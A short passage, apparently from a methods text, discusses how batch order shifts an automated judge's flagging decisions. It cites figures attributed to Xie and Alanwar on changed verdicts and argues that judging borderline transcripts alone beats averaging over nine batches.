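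Adding more orders brings diminishing returns for individual verdicts. Xie and Alanwar calculate that when a judge flags half of the items, 4.5% of decisions change even if context causes only 1% of the variation in the underlying scores. Averaging those scores over nine independent batches still leaves about a third as many changed decisions, and a majority vote leaves more. Judging a borderline transcript alone in a separate request is cheaper than judging it in nine batches.
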